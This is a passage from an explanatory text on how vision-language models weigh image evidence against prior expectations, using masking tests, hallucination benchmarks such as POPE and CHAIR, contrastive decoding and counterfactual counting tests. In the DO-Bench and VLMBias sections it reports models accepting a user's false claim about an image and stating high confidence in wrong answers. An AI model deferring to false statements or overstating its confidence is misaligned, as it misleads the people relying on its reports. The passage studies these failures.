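The odds on the left are those with the place visible, and the odds on the right are those with it covered. Dividing one by the other leaves the likelihood ratio in the square brackets, so for a coherent reasoner, meaning one whose probabilities obey Bayes' rule, the test recovers exactly what the pixels contributed. With prior odds of 4 to 1, the three photographs give:

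- (a) 12 ÷ 4 = 3
- (b) 4 ÷ 4 = 1, since there are no such pixels to cover
- (c) 1/50 ÷ 4 = 1/200

This ratio measures image support, the part of the case for a claim that comes from pixels showing the thing itself. In (a), covering the visible half of the sink lowers the model's confidence from 92% to 80%, but it would still answer "sink". On a logarithmic scale, those pixels account for 44% of the distance from even odds to 12 to 1, and context accounts for the rest. If a sharp view of the basin raised the ratio to 1,000, the image would account for 83%. The absence of a sink in (c) has the most image support of any fact in the three photographs, because covering the worktop would change the model's answer from a confident no to a yes.

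Hanson's objection still applies, since the probability of these pixels given a sink depends on knowing what sinks look like. Someone must also decide which pixels count as showing the sink. Fodor notes that working scientists draw the line between observation and inference relative to what they take for granted. They speak of observing stars through a telescope as long as nobody is questioning the telescope. Likewise, the masking test assumes general knowledge about sinks and measures what this picture adds.

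Researchers already use versions of the test. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) had Llama 3.2 Vision judge whether an image supported a statement, contradicted it or left it undecided. The researchers also cropped images at random or replaced them with solid black to find out how much the model relied on them. The three labels work well for the kitchen in (b), where "there is a sink" is undecided, and in (c), where the image contradicts it. In (a), they require a definite choice that giving odds would avoid.

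The mask has to cover the pixels before the encoder mixes information between patches, because removing the sink's image tokens afterwards could leave traces of the sink in the tokens around it. Vilas and colleagues hid the background, kept the object, and found that image tokens carry the identity of the scene throughout the network. This suggests that such information can spread far.

Asking a model whether it saw something is a poor substitute for masking. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes experiments that artificially activated a concept inside a model and then asked the model whether the concept was a thought or a visible object. The stronger the activation, the more often models reported the concept as visible. InternVL3.5-8B also made the opposite mistake, reporting an inserted thought for 150 of 151 pictures when there was none. It often named something associated with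 the visible object, such as "ripe" for an apple.

### The hidden half of a cat

An inference can be much safer than an observation. If a photograph shows the front half of a cat, with a fence hiding the rest, the claim that there is a cat has strong image support, because covering the front half would remove the evidence for it. No pixels show the hind legs, so the claim that the cat has two of them has an image support of 1, the same as for the sink outside the frame. But if only one cat in 500 has lost a hind leg, the odds that both are there are 499 to 1, far better than the 12 to 1 for the half-visible sink.

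Hanson would say that the viewer simply sees a cat. Hanson's example is a drawing of a bear clinging to the far side of a tree, where seeing the bear involves seeing that a walk round the trunk would reveal it. This matches ordinary speech, since nobody reports seeing "the front half of a cat", and the masking test doesn't require them to. It only identifies the hind legs as something a viewer could be wrong about without misreading any pixels.

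The claim about the hind legs does depend on the image indirectly, because the model also stops making it if the tester covers the front of the cat. Perez and Fusco describe the same kind of dependence in street photographs. When a parked car hides part of a pavement, a model can estimate the full width from the visible strip, the road markings and the usual size of a car. A tester should therefore cover the thing itself and, separately, the clues to it. If the model still makes the claim when the thing is covered but not when the clues are, the claim is an inference from something visible, which is better grounded in the picture than a claim the model would make in both cases.

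### A uniform read as a job

A model that sees a shop uniform and reports an employee is inferring the person's job from their clothes, and the strength of that inference depends on facts outside the image. Suppose that one in ten people in the shop is on the staff, and that 90% of staff and 1% of customers wear something that looks like the uniform. The likelihood ratio is 90, so seeing the uniform raises the odds that the person is an employee from 1:9 to 10:1. At a fancy-dress party, the same clothes would be almost no evidence that the person works in a shop.

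*The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes* (Hessel, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presents Sherlock, a dataset of such inferences. Crowdworkers drew a box around something they noticed in a photograph or film still, described it (the clue), and wrote down what it suggested (the inference). One worker inferred from a nametag that "she works here", while another inferred from people wearing nametags that they didn't know each other. The dataset contains 363,000 pairs of clues and inferences for 103,000 images.

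The workers also rated their confidence, marking 31% of inferences as definite, 51% as likely and 18% as possible. Even the definite ones usually went beyond the image, as when workers inferred recent rain from wet pavement. In a check of 17,000 pairs, other workers found 97.5% acceptable. The check measured whether an inference was reasonable, not whether it was true, since nobody verified details such as where the woman with the nametag worked.

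In one of the tasks built on Sherlock, a system is given an inference and must find the region of the image that prompted it. A tester would mask that region to hide the clue. The best system in the paper, a version of CLIP, matched inferences to regions correctly 87.2% of the time when choosing among boxes the workers had drawn. A person scored 92.3% on a sample. When the system had to choose among 100 boxes proposed by a program, its accuracy fell to 40.6%. These results are from 2022 and are weak evidence about current models, but they suggest that finding the evidence can be harder than recognising it among a few candidates.

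### A smile read as joy

Emotions are harder because the same pixels seem to show both the smile and the joy. If the tester covers the mouth, both claims may disappear. To separate them, the tester can keep the smile fixed by stating it in words and then check what the rest of the picture adds.

*VIBE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and Goldwasser, 2025) describes a clip in which a man smiles with tears in his eyes and slumped shoulders while his partner, in a hospital gown, comforts him. A model correctly reported the smile but took it as a sign of joy. As an invented example, suppose that nine in ten smiles express joy, and that the tears and posture are 30 times as likely without joy as with it. They then lower the odds of joy from 9:1 to 3:10, or from 90% to about 23%. Joy is therefore a much better guess when the tears and posture are hidden. If the model answers "joy" with equal confidence whether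 or not they are visible, it has relied on the smile and ignored them.

Chakraborty and colleagues define a visual cue as something directly observable, such as a smile or a wave, and treat its interpretation as a separate step. They prompt models to describe clips at different levels of inference:

- **Level 1** gives only cues, such as raised eyebrows and pursed lips.
- **Level 3** adds some interpretation, so that the eyebrows rise "in disapproval".
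- **Level 5** gives the conclusion, that the woman was furious.

When another language model had to name the speaker's emotion from these descriptions, it performed so badly with level 1 that the researchers left that level out of their final system. So removing all inference from a report can make it less useful.

To build the dataset, the researchers had people check each cue a model had reported, and then the model's interpretation of it. The checkers judged 27.3% of over 1,200 cues to be hallucinated and 27.5% of the remainder to be misinterpreted. The clips came from cases that models had already got wrong, so neither figure is an ordinary error rate. The checkers agreed 74.5% of the time about cues, where chance is 50%, and 52.8% of the time about interpretations, where chance is 33%. Agreement about cues was thus about half of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and agreement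 about interpretations about 30% of the way. This difference fits Fodor's idea that people can settle disputes by observation, although the checkers still disagreed a quarter of the time about supposedly observable cues.

The finished test has 994 questions, each giving a clip, a confirmed cue and two interpretations. People scored 92.5% and the best model, GPT-4o mini, scored 75.3%. GPT-4o mini got 90.1% right on questions where the original model had interpreted the cue correctly and the researchers had added a wrong emotion as the alternative. On questions where the original interpretation was wrong and the researchers had supplied the right emotion, it scored 31.1%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, while people scored 88.9%. Models apparently kept choosing the interpretation that another model had produced, whether or not the clip supported it. The models tested are small or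 old by now, and the human scores come from only two people, who answered 100 questions each.

### Limits of the masking test

A mask can itself hint at what it covers. A grey, basin-sized shape under a tap suggests a basin, and any patch suggests that somebody had something to hide. Suppose testers cover this part of the worktop twice as often when it holds a sink. A model that has learned this will start from odds of 8 to 1 with the mask in place, and the image support in (a) will seem to be 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 instead of 3. Using masks of a standard shape, and placing some where there is nothing of interest, reduces the problem. Random crops avoid revealing the object's outline but may leave the object in view. Painting in plausible worktop is worse, because it supplies evidence against the sink.

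The tester must also cover everything else that shows the object. If a kettle reflects the hidden sink, a model may see the sink in the reflection, and the result will look as if the model relied on context.

If a model isn't coherent, the test measures how much weight it gave the pixels, which may differ from how much it should have given them. The model that treated the bare worktop in (c) as a ratio of 1/2 would give odds of 4 to 1 with the mask and 2 to 1 without it. Anyone who knows that the ratio should be near 1/200 can see the error. Other errors don't change the ratio. A model that counts the kitchen context twice gives odds of 16 to 1 in (a) with the mask and 48 to 1 without it. It is overconfident both times, but the ratio is still 3, as it should be.

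A claim can depend on the image and still be false. If a model mistakes a white tray for a basin, covering the tray will remove the claim that there is a basin, because the tray caused it. The sink outside the frame in (b) has no support in the image, yet it is there four times in five.

### Counting the same expectation twice

Readers need to know when an answer is inferred, even if the inference is sound. The model's figure of 4 to 1 in (b) is reasonable, and a reader who simply adopts it makes no mistake. But a reader who already starts at 4 to 1, knowing that most kitchens have sinks, goes wrong by treating the model's answer as new evidence from the photograph, because this counts the same background knowledge twice.

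In (a) this reader multiplies the model's 12 to 1 by 4 and reaches 48 to 1, just as a model would if it counted the context twice. In (b) the reader reaches 16 to 1 from a photograph that contains no evidence about the sink. This is Jill's gossip circle with a model in Jack's place. Although neither the reader nor the model has reasoned badly about kitchens, the model's answer repeats the reader's own expectation and looks like confirmation of it.

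Mistaking inference for observation causes a larger error when there are several pictures. Suppose a surveyor takes three photographs of the same kitchen, none of which shows the place where the sink would be, and the model reports a sink at odds of 4 to 1 each time. A reader who starts at 4 to 1 and treats the reports as three independent sightings, each multiplying the odds by 4, arrives at 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 to 1, or 99.6%. The correct odds are still 4 to 1, because all three reports rest on the same assumption about kitchens.

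A reader who knows the model's prior can divide it out of the model's odds to recover the ratio, which is 3 in (a) and 1 in (b). But a caption normally gives only "There is a sink," without odds or a prior. A reader with better local knowledge also needs the ratio. For the building firm's half-finished kitchens, using the ratio of 3 gives the correct 43%, but a reader who mistakes the model's 12 to 1 odds for the ratio gets odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

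## Objects reported because they usually appear together

Photograph (c) clearly shows the place where a sink would be, and there is only worktop there. If a model still reports a sink, this is an object hallucination, a report of an object that is not in the image. A common cause is co-occurrence bias, the tendency to report an object because it often appears with other things in the image. Cupboards and a cooker can be enough to make a model report a sink.

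Models learn this bias because it reduces their errors in training. If four out of five kitchens in the training photographs have a sink, a model does better by raising the probability of "sink" whenever it recognises a kitchen, and it can do this without learning what a sink looks like. Captions rarely list what a room lacks, so the fifth kitchen does little to correct the bias. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as confounding, because the way objects cluster together affects both the photographs and the model's answers. The answers then match most photographs even if the model ignores the pixels that would show the sink, and they are wrong only when a photograph departs from the usual pattern.

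### One caption, word by word

Suppose a model is describing photograph (c), which also shows a kettle further along the worktop, and has so far written "A kitchen with a cooker and a". The opening "A" depends on almost nothing in the picture, and "with a" is mostly grammar. "Kitchen" depends heavily on the picture, since thousands of other nouns could have followed "A". "Cooker" depends partly on the visible cooker and partly on the word "kitchen". For the next noun, the caption so far makes "sink" very likely, while the picture supports "kettle".

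The decoder gives each candidate word a score, and the odds between two words are e raised to the difference between their scores. If "sink" scores 2.0 and "kettle" 1.5, the odds are e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1 for "sink". With no other candidates, "sink" has a probability of 62%. Once the model has written "sink", it is also more likely to mention a chrome tap or a pile of washing-up.

Li, Zhou and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, examined such scores for a photograph of a person, a bed and a remote control. The photograph had no television or laptop in it, yet the words for both scored higher than the words for absent objects that seldom appear near a remote.

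The image's influence also tends to fade as a description goes on. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, compared LLaVA-1.5's next-token probabilities with and without the image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical, averaged 1.36 at the first token and 0.42 at the thirteenth. The decline is uneven, and some of it may only reflect the many grammatical filler words in the middle of a sentence.

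Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a comparison in *HII-DPO* that is harder to explain that way. They covered an expected object in each photograph, such as the train on a railway line, and kept photographs on which several models made errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered yes 3.6% of the time when asked directly whether the object was visible, but mentioned the object in 47% of its detailed descriptions of the same photographs. The model could usually answer correctly when asked about the object, but often failed to use that ability when writing a description.

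### CHAIR and POPE

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the first widely used measure, CHAIR, in 2018. A program finds the objects named in a caption, using a list of 80 categories and their synonyms, and checks them against human labels for the photograph. It then calculates two rates:

CHAIR-I = mentions of objects not in the image / all mentions of objects

CHAIR-S = captions with at least one such mention / all captions

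If the caption of photograph (c) names a cooker, a kettle and a sink, one of the three mentions is false, and the whole caption counts as hallucinated.

CHAIR scores depend heavily on how much a model writes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate Language Priors in Large Vision-Language Models by Cross-Images Contrastive Decoding*, found false objects in 24.4% of LLaVA-1.5's captions when they stopped it at 64 tokens and in 54.6% when they allowed 512. Longer captions have more chances to include a false object, but the share of object mentions that were false also rose, from 8.9% to 16.4%. The longer captions were about twice as long, so if mentions are spread evenly, roughly 24% of those in the second half must have been false. That fits the account of errors building up, although models may also name the obvious objects first. A caption that reads "A room" would get a perfect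 score, so researchers usually also report recall, the share of the labelled objects that the caption mentions.

POPE (2023) uses questions such as "Is there a sink in the image?" instead of captions. Half of the questions are about objects that are present, and the other half are about absent objects from three lists. The first list contains random objects, the second contains objects that are common across the whole collection of photographs, and the third contains objects that often accompany something visible in the image. The third list, labeled "adversarial", targets co-occurrence bias.

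Ren and colleagues' precision and recall figures for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, imply that the model wrongly identified about 6% of the random objects, 9% of the common ones and 15% of the usual companions as present. The share of present objects it correctly identified barely changed. Some of the difference may come from the labels, since usual companions are more likely to be in the photograph without a label.

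POPE no longer separates models well. Xu and colleagues ran it on seven open models from 2024 and 2025, and all scored between 85.9% and 88.7%. False objects remain a bigger problem in captions. Zhao and colleagues found that 41.2% of Qwen2.5-VL's long captions mentioned an object that was not in the image, and that 11.5% of its object mentions were false.

### Replacing one object in the picture

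Xu and colleagues edited photographs one object at a time to test whether a particular object causes a false report. Comparing different photographs can't establish this, because they differ in many other ways. In one photograph, the researchers replaced a skier with a bear and left the skis and the snow. They used a language model to help choose replacements that rarely appear with the remaining objects and an image generator to paint them in, then discarded poor results. This gave them 1,387 edited versions of 757 photographs, and 9,709 questions.

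Researchers asked models about the skis, the bear, and absent objects that often accompany people, such as a snowboard. If seeing a person had been prompting models to report a snowboard, they should report one less often once the person is gone.

| Model | False yes to usual companions, original | False yes to usual companions, edited | Replacement object missed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 18.9% | 17.8% | 6.8% | 2.4 |
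| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8% | 14.6% | 7.4% | 2.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6% | 20.5% | 29.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4% | 1.9% | 27.3% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 9.0% | 7.5% | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.6% | 12.3% | 21.4% | 2.0 |

Replacing one object reduced Kimi-VL's false reports by about 41%, but made very little difference for LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those two models may still have co-occurrence bias, because the test measures only the replaced object's influence, and the snow and skis that could also lead a model to report a snowboard were still in the image.

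All nine models also became 1.8 to 8.1 percentage points worse at reporting the objects that Xu and colleagues had left in the images, such as the skis. The models may have been using the person to recognise the skis, but the editing may also have damaged the skis, a risk Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Missing what does not belong

Co-occurrence bias can also make a model miss an object that is present. Biederman's students missed more objects in unlikely settings than in normal ones. Models face a similar task with images like the bear on skis, and they missed between 6.8% and 29.3% of the replacement objects.

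Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to this error, pointing to Qwen2.5-VL's high rate compared with the older LLaVA-NeXT's. But Qwen2.5-VL is more likely to answer "no" about any object, including objects that really are absent. The last column of the table gives d′, a measure that allows for this tendency, for the edited photographs. It counts replacement objects found as hits and false reports of usual companions as false alarms. Qwen2.5-VL scores slightly higher than LLaVA-NeXT. The calculation is rough because the hits and false alarms concern different objects, but it does not support the idea that the newer model is worse at detecting unexpected objects.

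The experiment also doesn't test the same objects in places where they fit. A model that misses a bear painted onto a ski slope might also miss one painted just as skillfully into a forest.

### Pressure from the prompt and closer views

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed *DO-Bench* to separate errors caused by outside pressure on a model from errors caused by poor perception. They generated 124 artificial scenes, each with one object that doesn't belong, and made a version of each in which a typical object was missing. The models answered ten yes-or-no questions per scene.

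To apply pressure, the researchers kept the picture fixed and put a misleading sentence before the question. For an object in plain view, the user first "suspects", then "believes" and finally is "certain" that there is no such object. For perception, they asked a neutral question about the out-of-place object and showed it in two closer views, one with its immediate neighbours and one almost alone. They summarised the results in two scores:

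PerceptionAbility = 100 − average percentage of out-of-place objects denied in the two closer views

PriorRobust = 100 × (1 − average error rate from no pressure to the strongest pressure)

The error rate in PriorRobust gives equal weight to denying the object that is present and reporting the one that is absent.

| Model | Accuracy | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 28.6% | 89.1 | 8.4 |
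| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7% | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 69.9% | 85.5 | 65.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 72.8% | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 92.7 | 91.5 |

A model that gave the same answer to every question would score 50 on PriorRobust. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 scored far below that, so they must often have adopted the user's false statement. The commercial models resisted false statements much better. But in the closer views, where the user made no false statement, GPT-5.2 still denied that one in eight out-of-place objects was present. Newer versions of all three commercial model families have since come out. Within the InternVL2.5 family, robustness rose from 36.7 for the 2-billion-parameter model to 65.7 for the 8-billion one, but the 38-billion and 78-billion models scored lower, at 58.9 and 63.8.

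Some models missed objects much more often than they falsely reported them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to acknowledge 56% of the objects that were present and falsely reported about 2% of those that were absent, although many of the misses came after it had read that the object wasn't there.

DO-Bench provides less evidence about co-occurrence than its terms suggest. The misleading sentence that Wang and colleagues call a "contextual prior" comes from the user, not the scene, so a model that accepts it may be deferring to the user. The closer views don't isolate perception either, because they enlarge the object and also cut away the surroundings that make it unexpected, so either change could explain a correct answer. PerceptionAbility also counts only objects that are present, so a model that always said yes would score 100.

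The experiment gives more convincing evidence about how pressure and visibility combine. Wang and colleagues tested four InternVL2.5 models with every combination of pressure level and view. More pressure increased denials in every view, and a closer view reduced them at every level of pressure. For most of the models, the two effects were roughly additive, so better visual evidence helped, but a misleading sentence could still affect the answer. A check on 50 real photographs showed similar trends.

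### Errors on the training images

Models can report an object that has been covered up, even in photographs from a collection commonly used for training. Li and colleagues, several of whom also built POPE, took 500 photographs from one such COCO collection, put a black patch over one object in each, and asked whether that object was in the image, counting "no" as correct. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 49% of the time, and most of the other models scored below 70%. Within the Qwen2-VL family, accuracy fell as size increased, from 94.2% for the smallest model to 77.8% and then 64.2% for the largest.

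Li and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more on images they have seen in training. Their main results show only that models make many errors on such images, because those results include no matched set of unseen photographs. The black patch also hides the object without showing that it is absent. A laptop behind the patch is more like the sink outside the frame in photograph (b) than the missing sink in (c). A model that answers yes is wrong about what the image shows, even though the laptop was in front of the camera.

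The researchers also looked for the source of the errors inside a model. They used ordinary photographs to train simple classifiers to detect an object from the model's internal activity, then tested the classifiers on the patched photographs. The classifiers were still about 95% accurate at the last layer before the output, while the model's own answers were right about 81% of the time. Li and colleagues infer that the bias lies mainly in the output layer, which turns internal activity into words. It seems safer to conclude only that the information needed for a correct answer was available near the end of the process and the model didn't make full use of it. A classifier trained for a single object has a much easier task than an output layer that must be able to produce every possible sentence.

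Ren and colleagues also blame the language side, but one of their two arguments is weak. They took the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested whether its image encoder, CLIP, could detect the object. CLIP was right 83% of the time. But the precision and recall they report imply that in about 82% of these questions, the object was present and LLaVA-1.5 had said it wasn't, so always answering "present" would have done almost as well as CLIP. The same figures imply that when LLaVA-1.5 had reported an absent object, CLIP was also wrong about 85% of the time. In those cases the error may well have begun in the encoder.

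Their better argument is that when LLaVA-1.5 answered wrongly, its probabilities were closer to those it gave without any image, with a divergence of 0.46 compared with 1.20 for correct answers. The image evidently affected the wrong answers less, whichever component was at fault.

### Contrastive decoding

If a model would write "sink" without seeing the picture, one remedy is to subtract that tendency. Contrastive decoding runs the model twice for each token, once with the image and once without the proper image, and combines the scores:

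new score = score with image + α × (score with image − score without it)

The number α sets the strength of the correction. In the caption of photograph (c), "sink" scored 2.0 and "kettle" 1.5. Suppose they score 2.5 and 0.5 without the picture. With α = 1, the new score for "sink" is 2.0 + (2.0 − 2.5) = 1.5, and for "kettle" it is 1.5 + (1.5 − 0.5) = 2.5. The probability of "sink" falls from 62% to 27%, and the model writes "kettle".

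Ren and colleagues' method, NoLan, removes the image entirely for the second run. Its simple version uses α = 1. The other version varies α between 0.8 and 1.6 and corrects more strongly when the image makes little difference to the probabilities. NoLan improved accuracy on POPE by up to 8.4 points without training, though it took about a third longer per token.

Zhao and colleagues instead substitute an unrelated photograph. They reason that a model trained on pictures behaves abnormally without one, and that its expectations from language stay much the same whatever the picture. Their method leaves a token alone if its probability is nearly the same with either photograph, which protects ordinary grammar. It reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's long captions with a false object from 54.6% to 43.8%. When they removed the image instead, the share stayed at 54.6%, though the percentage of object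 mentions that were false fell slightly. This suggests that NoLan's gains on yes-or-no questions may not carry over to captions.

The formula has a simple meaning in terms of odds. For a model that follows Bayes' rule, the difference between the two scores reflects the likelihood ratio of the image, so the method amounts to:

new odds = (likelihood ratio)^(1 + α) × odds without the image

This is the earlier formula for weighting evidence, with w = 1 + α. Contrastive decoding keeps the prior but gives the image more weight, which is the right correction for a model that gives it too little. For example, the model that treated the bare worktop in (c) as a ratio of 1/2 arrived at odds of 2 to 1 for a sink. If the caption mentions a kitchen, the odds without the picture are 4 to 1, and α = 1 lowers the odds with the picture to (1/2)² × 4 = 1, or 1 to 1. In (b) the ratio is 1, so the odds of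 a sink outside the frame don't change.

But the calculation changes if the text hasn't yet mentioned a kitchen. Without the picture, the odds of a sink might then be only 1 to 9. The picture shows a kitchen, which raises the odds to 2 to 1, so it appears to favor a sink by a factor of 18. With α = 1, the new odds are 18² × 1/9 = 36 to 1, and the false report becomes almost certain. The method strengthens expectations that come from the visible surroundings, even though it weakens those that come from words. A better comparison would use the same photograph with the sink's place covered, as in the masking test, but a model writing a caption doesn't know in advance what to cover. Zhao and colleagues found no strong link between the results and how similar the substitute photograph was to the original, so this danger may be smaller than the calculation implies.

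Published results are mixed on whether these methods also make models miss real objects. NoLan raised the share of objects present in POPE's COCO photographs that LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised from 72.8% to about 76%, but lowered InstructBLIP-7B's share from 79.2% to about 74%. Zhao and colleagues' method raised the share of real objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned in long captions from 72.6% to 75.0%, but lowered it from 69.4% to 60.5% on Qwen2-VL and from 65.7% to 60.0% on Qwen2.5-VL. Part of the reduction in false objects on these two newer models came with a loss of real ones.

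### Training on pictures that induce the error

Yang and colleagues change the model itself. They cover an object in a photograph, ask the model for ten descriptions, and keep the picture if at least five mention the hidden object. They then collect pairs of sentences that continue the same description, one naming only objects that a detection program can find and the other naming at least one that it can't. Training raises the probability of the accurate sentence relative to the other. The method, direct preference optimisation, minimises this loss:

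loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₊ / p₊ before) − log(p₋ / p₋ before)])

Here p₊ and p₋ are the model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected sentences, "before" marks their values before training, β sets the strength, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected sentence to the preferred one.

On about 800 test pictures chosen because several models failed on them, training cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that mentioned the hidden object from 68.6% to 18.8%. When the model was asked directly, the rate at which it wrongly said the object was visible fell from 52.2% to 28.1%. Training with objects covered at random, without selecting pictures that fooled the model, lowered the rate in descriptions to 37.2%, so much of the benefit didn't depend on the selection. Scores on general tests changed little. LLaVA-1.5-7B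 gained 2.8 points on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 2.2.

In every one of these pictures, the hidden object was in the scene. One shows a man serving cake to a group of children, with the dining table covered up. The original model's description includes a dining table, while the retrained model's leaves it out. The second description is a better report of what is visible, but a table was a sensible inference, and the training gives the model no way to present it as an inference. A sentence such as "they are probably standing round a table" names an object that the detection program can't find, so it would apparently end up among the rejected sentences.

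Li and colleagues' remedy also appears to have made two models less likely to say yes when an object was in plain view. They retrain only the output layer, making the phrases in which a model has named absent objects less probable. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on patched photographs from 49.0% to 84.2%. But their other figures imply that its recognition of the same objects in the unpatched photographs fell from 95.4% to about 82%, and that Qwen2-VL-72B's fell from 94.6% to about 85%.

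Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their training could work either by making a model better at noticing what is missing or by weakening its expectations, and that weaker expectations can hurt performance on tasks that need common sense. Wu and colleagues' results on partly hidden objects suggest the same risk. The kitchen example shows why the usual tests can't distinguish the two changes. The model that reports a sink in (c) at 67% could learn to give the worktop its proper weight, which would lower its confidence in (c) to 2% and leave (a) at 92% and (b) at 80%. Or it could lose its knowledge of kitchens and start from even odds. Its confidence in (c) would then fall to 33%, so it would stop reporting the sink there, but its confidence would also fall to 75% in (a) and 50% in (b). Only a test that includes pictures like (a) and (b), with questions about what is probably there as well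 as what is visible, would reveal the loss.

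## When a model's expectation beats a clear picture

A model that reports a sink in photograph (c) adds an object that isn't there. Giving the image too little weight can also make a model misreport a detail of an object in the image. When researchers show models a peacock with three legs and ask how many legs it has, the models often answer two. This is prior override, in which a model gives the expected answer although the image clearly shows a different one.

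A model asked how many legs a peacock has can count them, or it can recognise the peacock and recall that birds have two legs. Both methods give the answer "two" for a normal peacock, so an ordinary photograph can't show which one the model used. Researchers therefore use counterfactual images, which they edit so that a familiar thing breaks the usual pattern. If the normal and edited versions differ only in the legs, nothing else in the scene can explain a change in accuracy.

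Suppose a model recalls the usual number for a share r of the pictures and counts in the rest, with accuracy a. Recall is always right on normal pictures and always wrong on edited ones, so:

accuracy on normal pictures = r + (1 − r) × a

accuracy on edited pictures = (1 − r) × a

The difference between a model's accuracy on normal pictures and its accuracy on edited ones is r, the share of the time it recalls an answer instead of counting. A model that recalls 40% of the time and otherwise counts with 85% accuracy would score 91% on normal pictures, which looks like competent counting, and 51% on edited ones. Real models may not separate recall from counting this neatly. The calculation also assumes that the edited parts are as easy to count as the normal ones, which researchers check by testing people.

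Animals are a severe test because models have strong expectations about their bodies. Suppose that pictures of two-legged birds outnumber pictures of three-legged ones by 10,000 to 1, and that a clear view of three legs favours "three" by a million to 1. The correct odds are then 100 to 1 for three legs. A model that gives the image half its proper weight (w = 0.5) gets odds of 10 to 1 for two legs. A model will make this mistake if it discards a little over a third of the evidence, compared with about three quarters for the sink.

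### VLMBias

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Their benchmark, VLMBias, includes birds with a third leg, mammals with a fifth, Adidas shoes with a fourth stripe, flags with a star too many or too few, and chessboards with an extra row. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models made no mistakes on 66 normal pictures. On the edited ones, they averaged 17% accuracy and gave the expected answer 76% of the time. They counted the legs of the altered animals correctly only 2% of the time.

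Vo and colleagues tested models on six well-known optical illusions, each in its original form and in a version altered to reverse the correct answer. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for instance, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them, while in the altered version the two circles really do differ in size. The three OpenAI models got 90% to 92% of the originals right and 5% to 12% of the altered versions. Guessing would give 50% on both, so these models were mostly giving the textbook answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was an exception, getting 43% of the originals and 66% of the altered versions right.

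The 17% average includes both versions of the illusions, where the models scored 51%. Their average on the other six tasks is about 11%.

One of those tasks shows that an expectation can come from the image itself rather than from training. Vo and colleagues drew grids of dice-like cells in which the number of dots follows a regular pattern, except in one cell. No model can have memorised these grids, yet the models counted the dots in the odd cell correctly only 22% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern.

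Asking again doesn't expose the error. When Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 the questions five times, the models gave their most frequent answer 93% of the time. Their stated confidence averaged 91%, but they were right only 18% of the time.

Some of the pictures are not clear, however. The emblem on a car is tiny, and the models got 0.4% of the altered car logos right, compared with 18% of the larger shoe logos. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark. Removing the background more than doubled the models' average accuracy, to 38%, and cut the share of expected answers to 35%. Vo and colleagues conclude that familiar surroundings prompt the expected answer. But for some pictures, removing the background involved cropping, which can also make the altered part easier to see.

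### CounterCount

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tried to rule out poor visibility. They had an image generator make a normal picture and then change the number of one part, producing, for example, a rabbit with four ears, a car with six wheels or a cottage with three chimneys. People checked every pair and rejected those in which the change was unclear. The remaining 554 pairs cover 379 subjects. Most use small numbers, because models count less reliably as numbers grow. Each question offered four options, including the correct number and the usual one.

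| | Normal pictures | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The usual number accounted for 77% of the models' errors on edited pictures, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. When models had to supply their own number, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 46.8% and about 74% of the errors were still the usual number, so the options didn't cause the effect.

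By the earlier calculation, the models relied on recall for about 42% of the pictures and counted the rest with about 85% accuracy. The 42% is fairly close to the 39.1% of answers on edited pictures that gave the usual number. Another 11.4% of answers on edited pictures were wrong in other ways, compared with a total error rate of 8.4% on normal pictures. So the edited parts may have been slightly harder to count, but that explains very little of the fall in accuracy.

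The human scores aren't fully comparable with the models' scores, because each human answer is the majority vote of 25 people, while a model answers alone. If every viewer were right 70% of the time and erred independently, the majority would still be right on about 98% of the pictures. Voting could therefore hide some difficulty with the edited pictures, but not as much as the models had. If individual viewers had been as divided as the models' answers were, the vote would have given the right number only about 70% of the time.

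Models were much more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one. They gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of the pictures with parts removed, such as one of an animal's four legs, and for 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Some of this difference is reasonable, because one leg often hides another in ordinary photographs, while nothing similar explains an extra leg. If one in twenty pictures of a four-legged cat shows only three legs, that view is at most 20 times as likely with a three-legged cat as with a four-legged one. If only one cat in 500 has lost a leg, a cat that appears to have three legs is still about 25 times as likely to have four. But the edited areas in CounterCount are in full view, so a model that answers "four" there has missed evidence that no leg is hidden.

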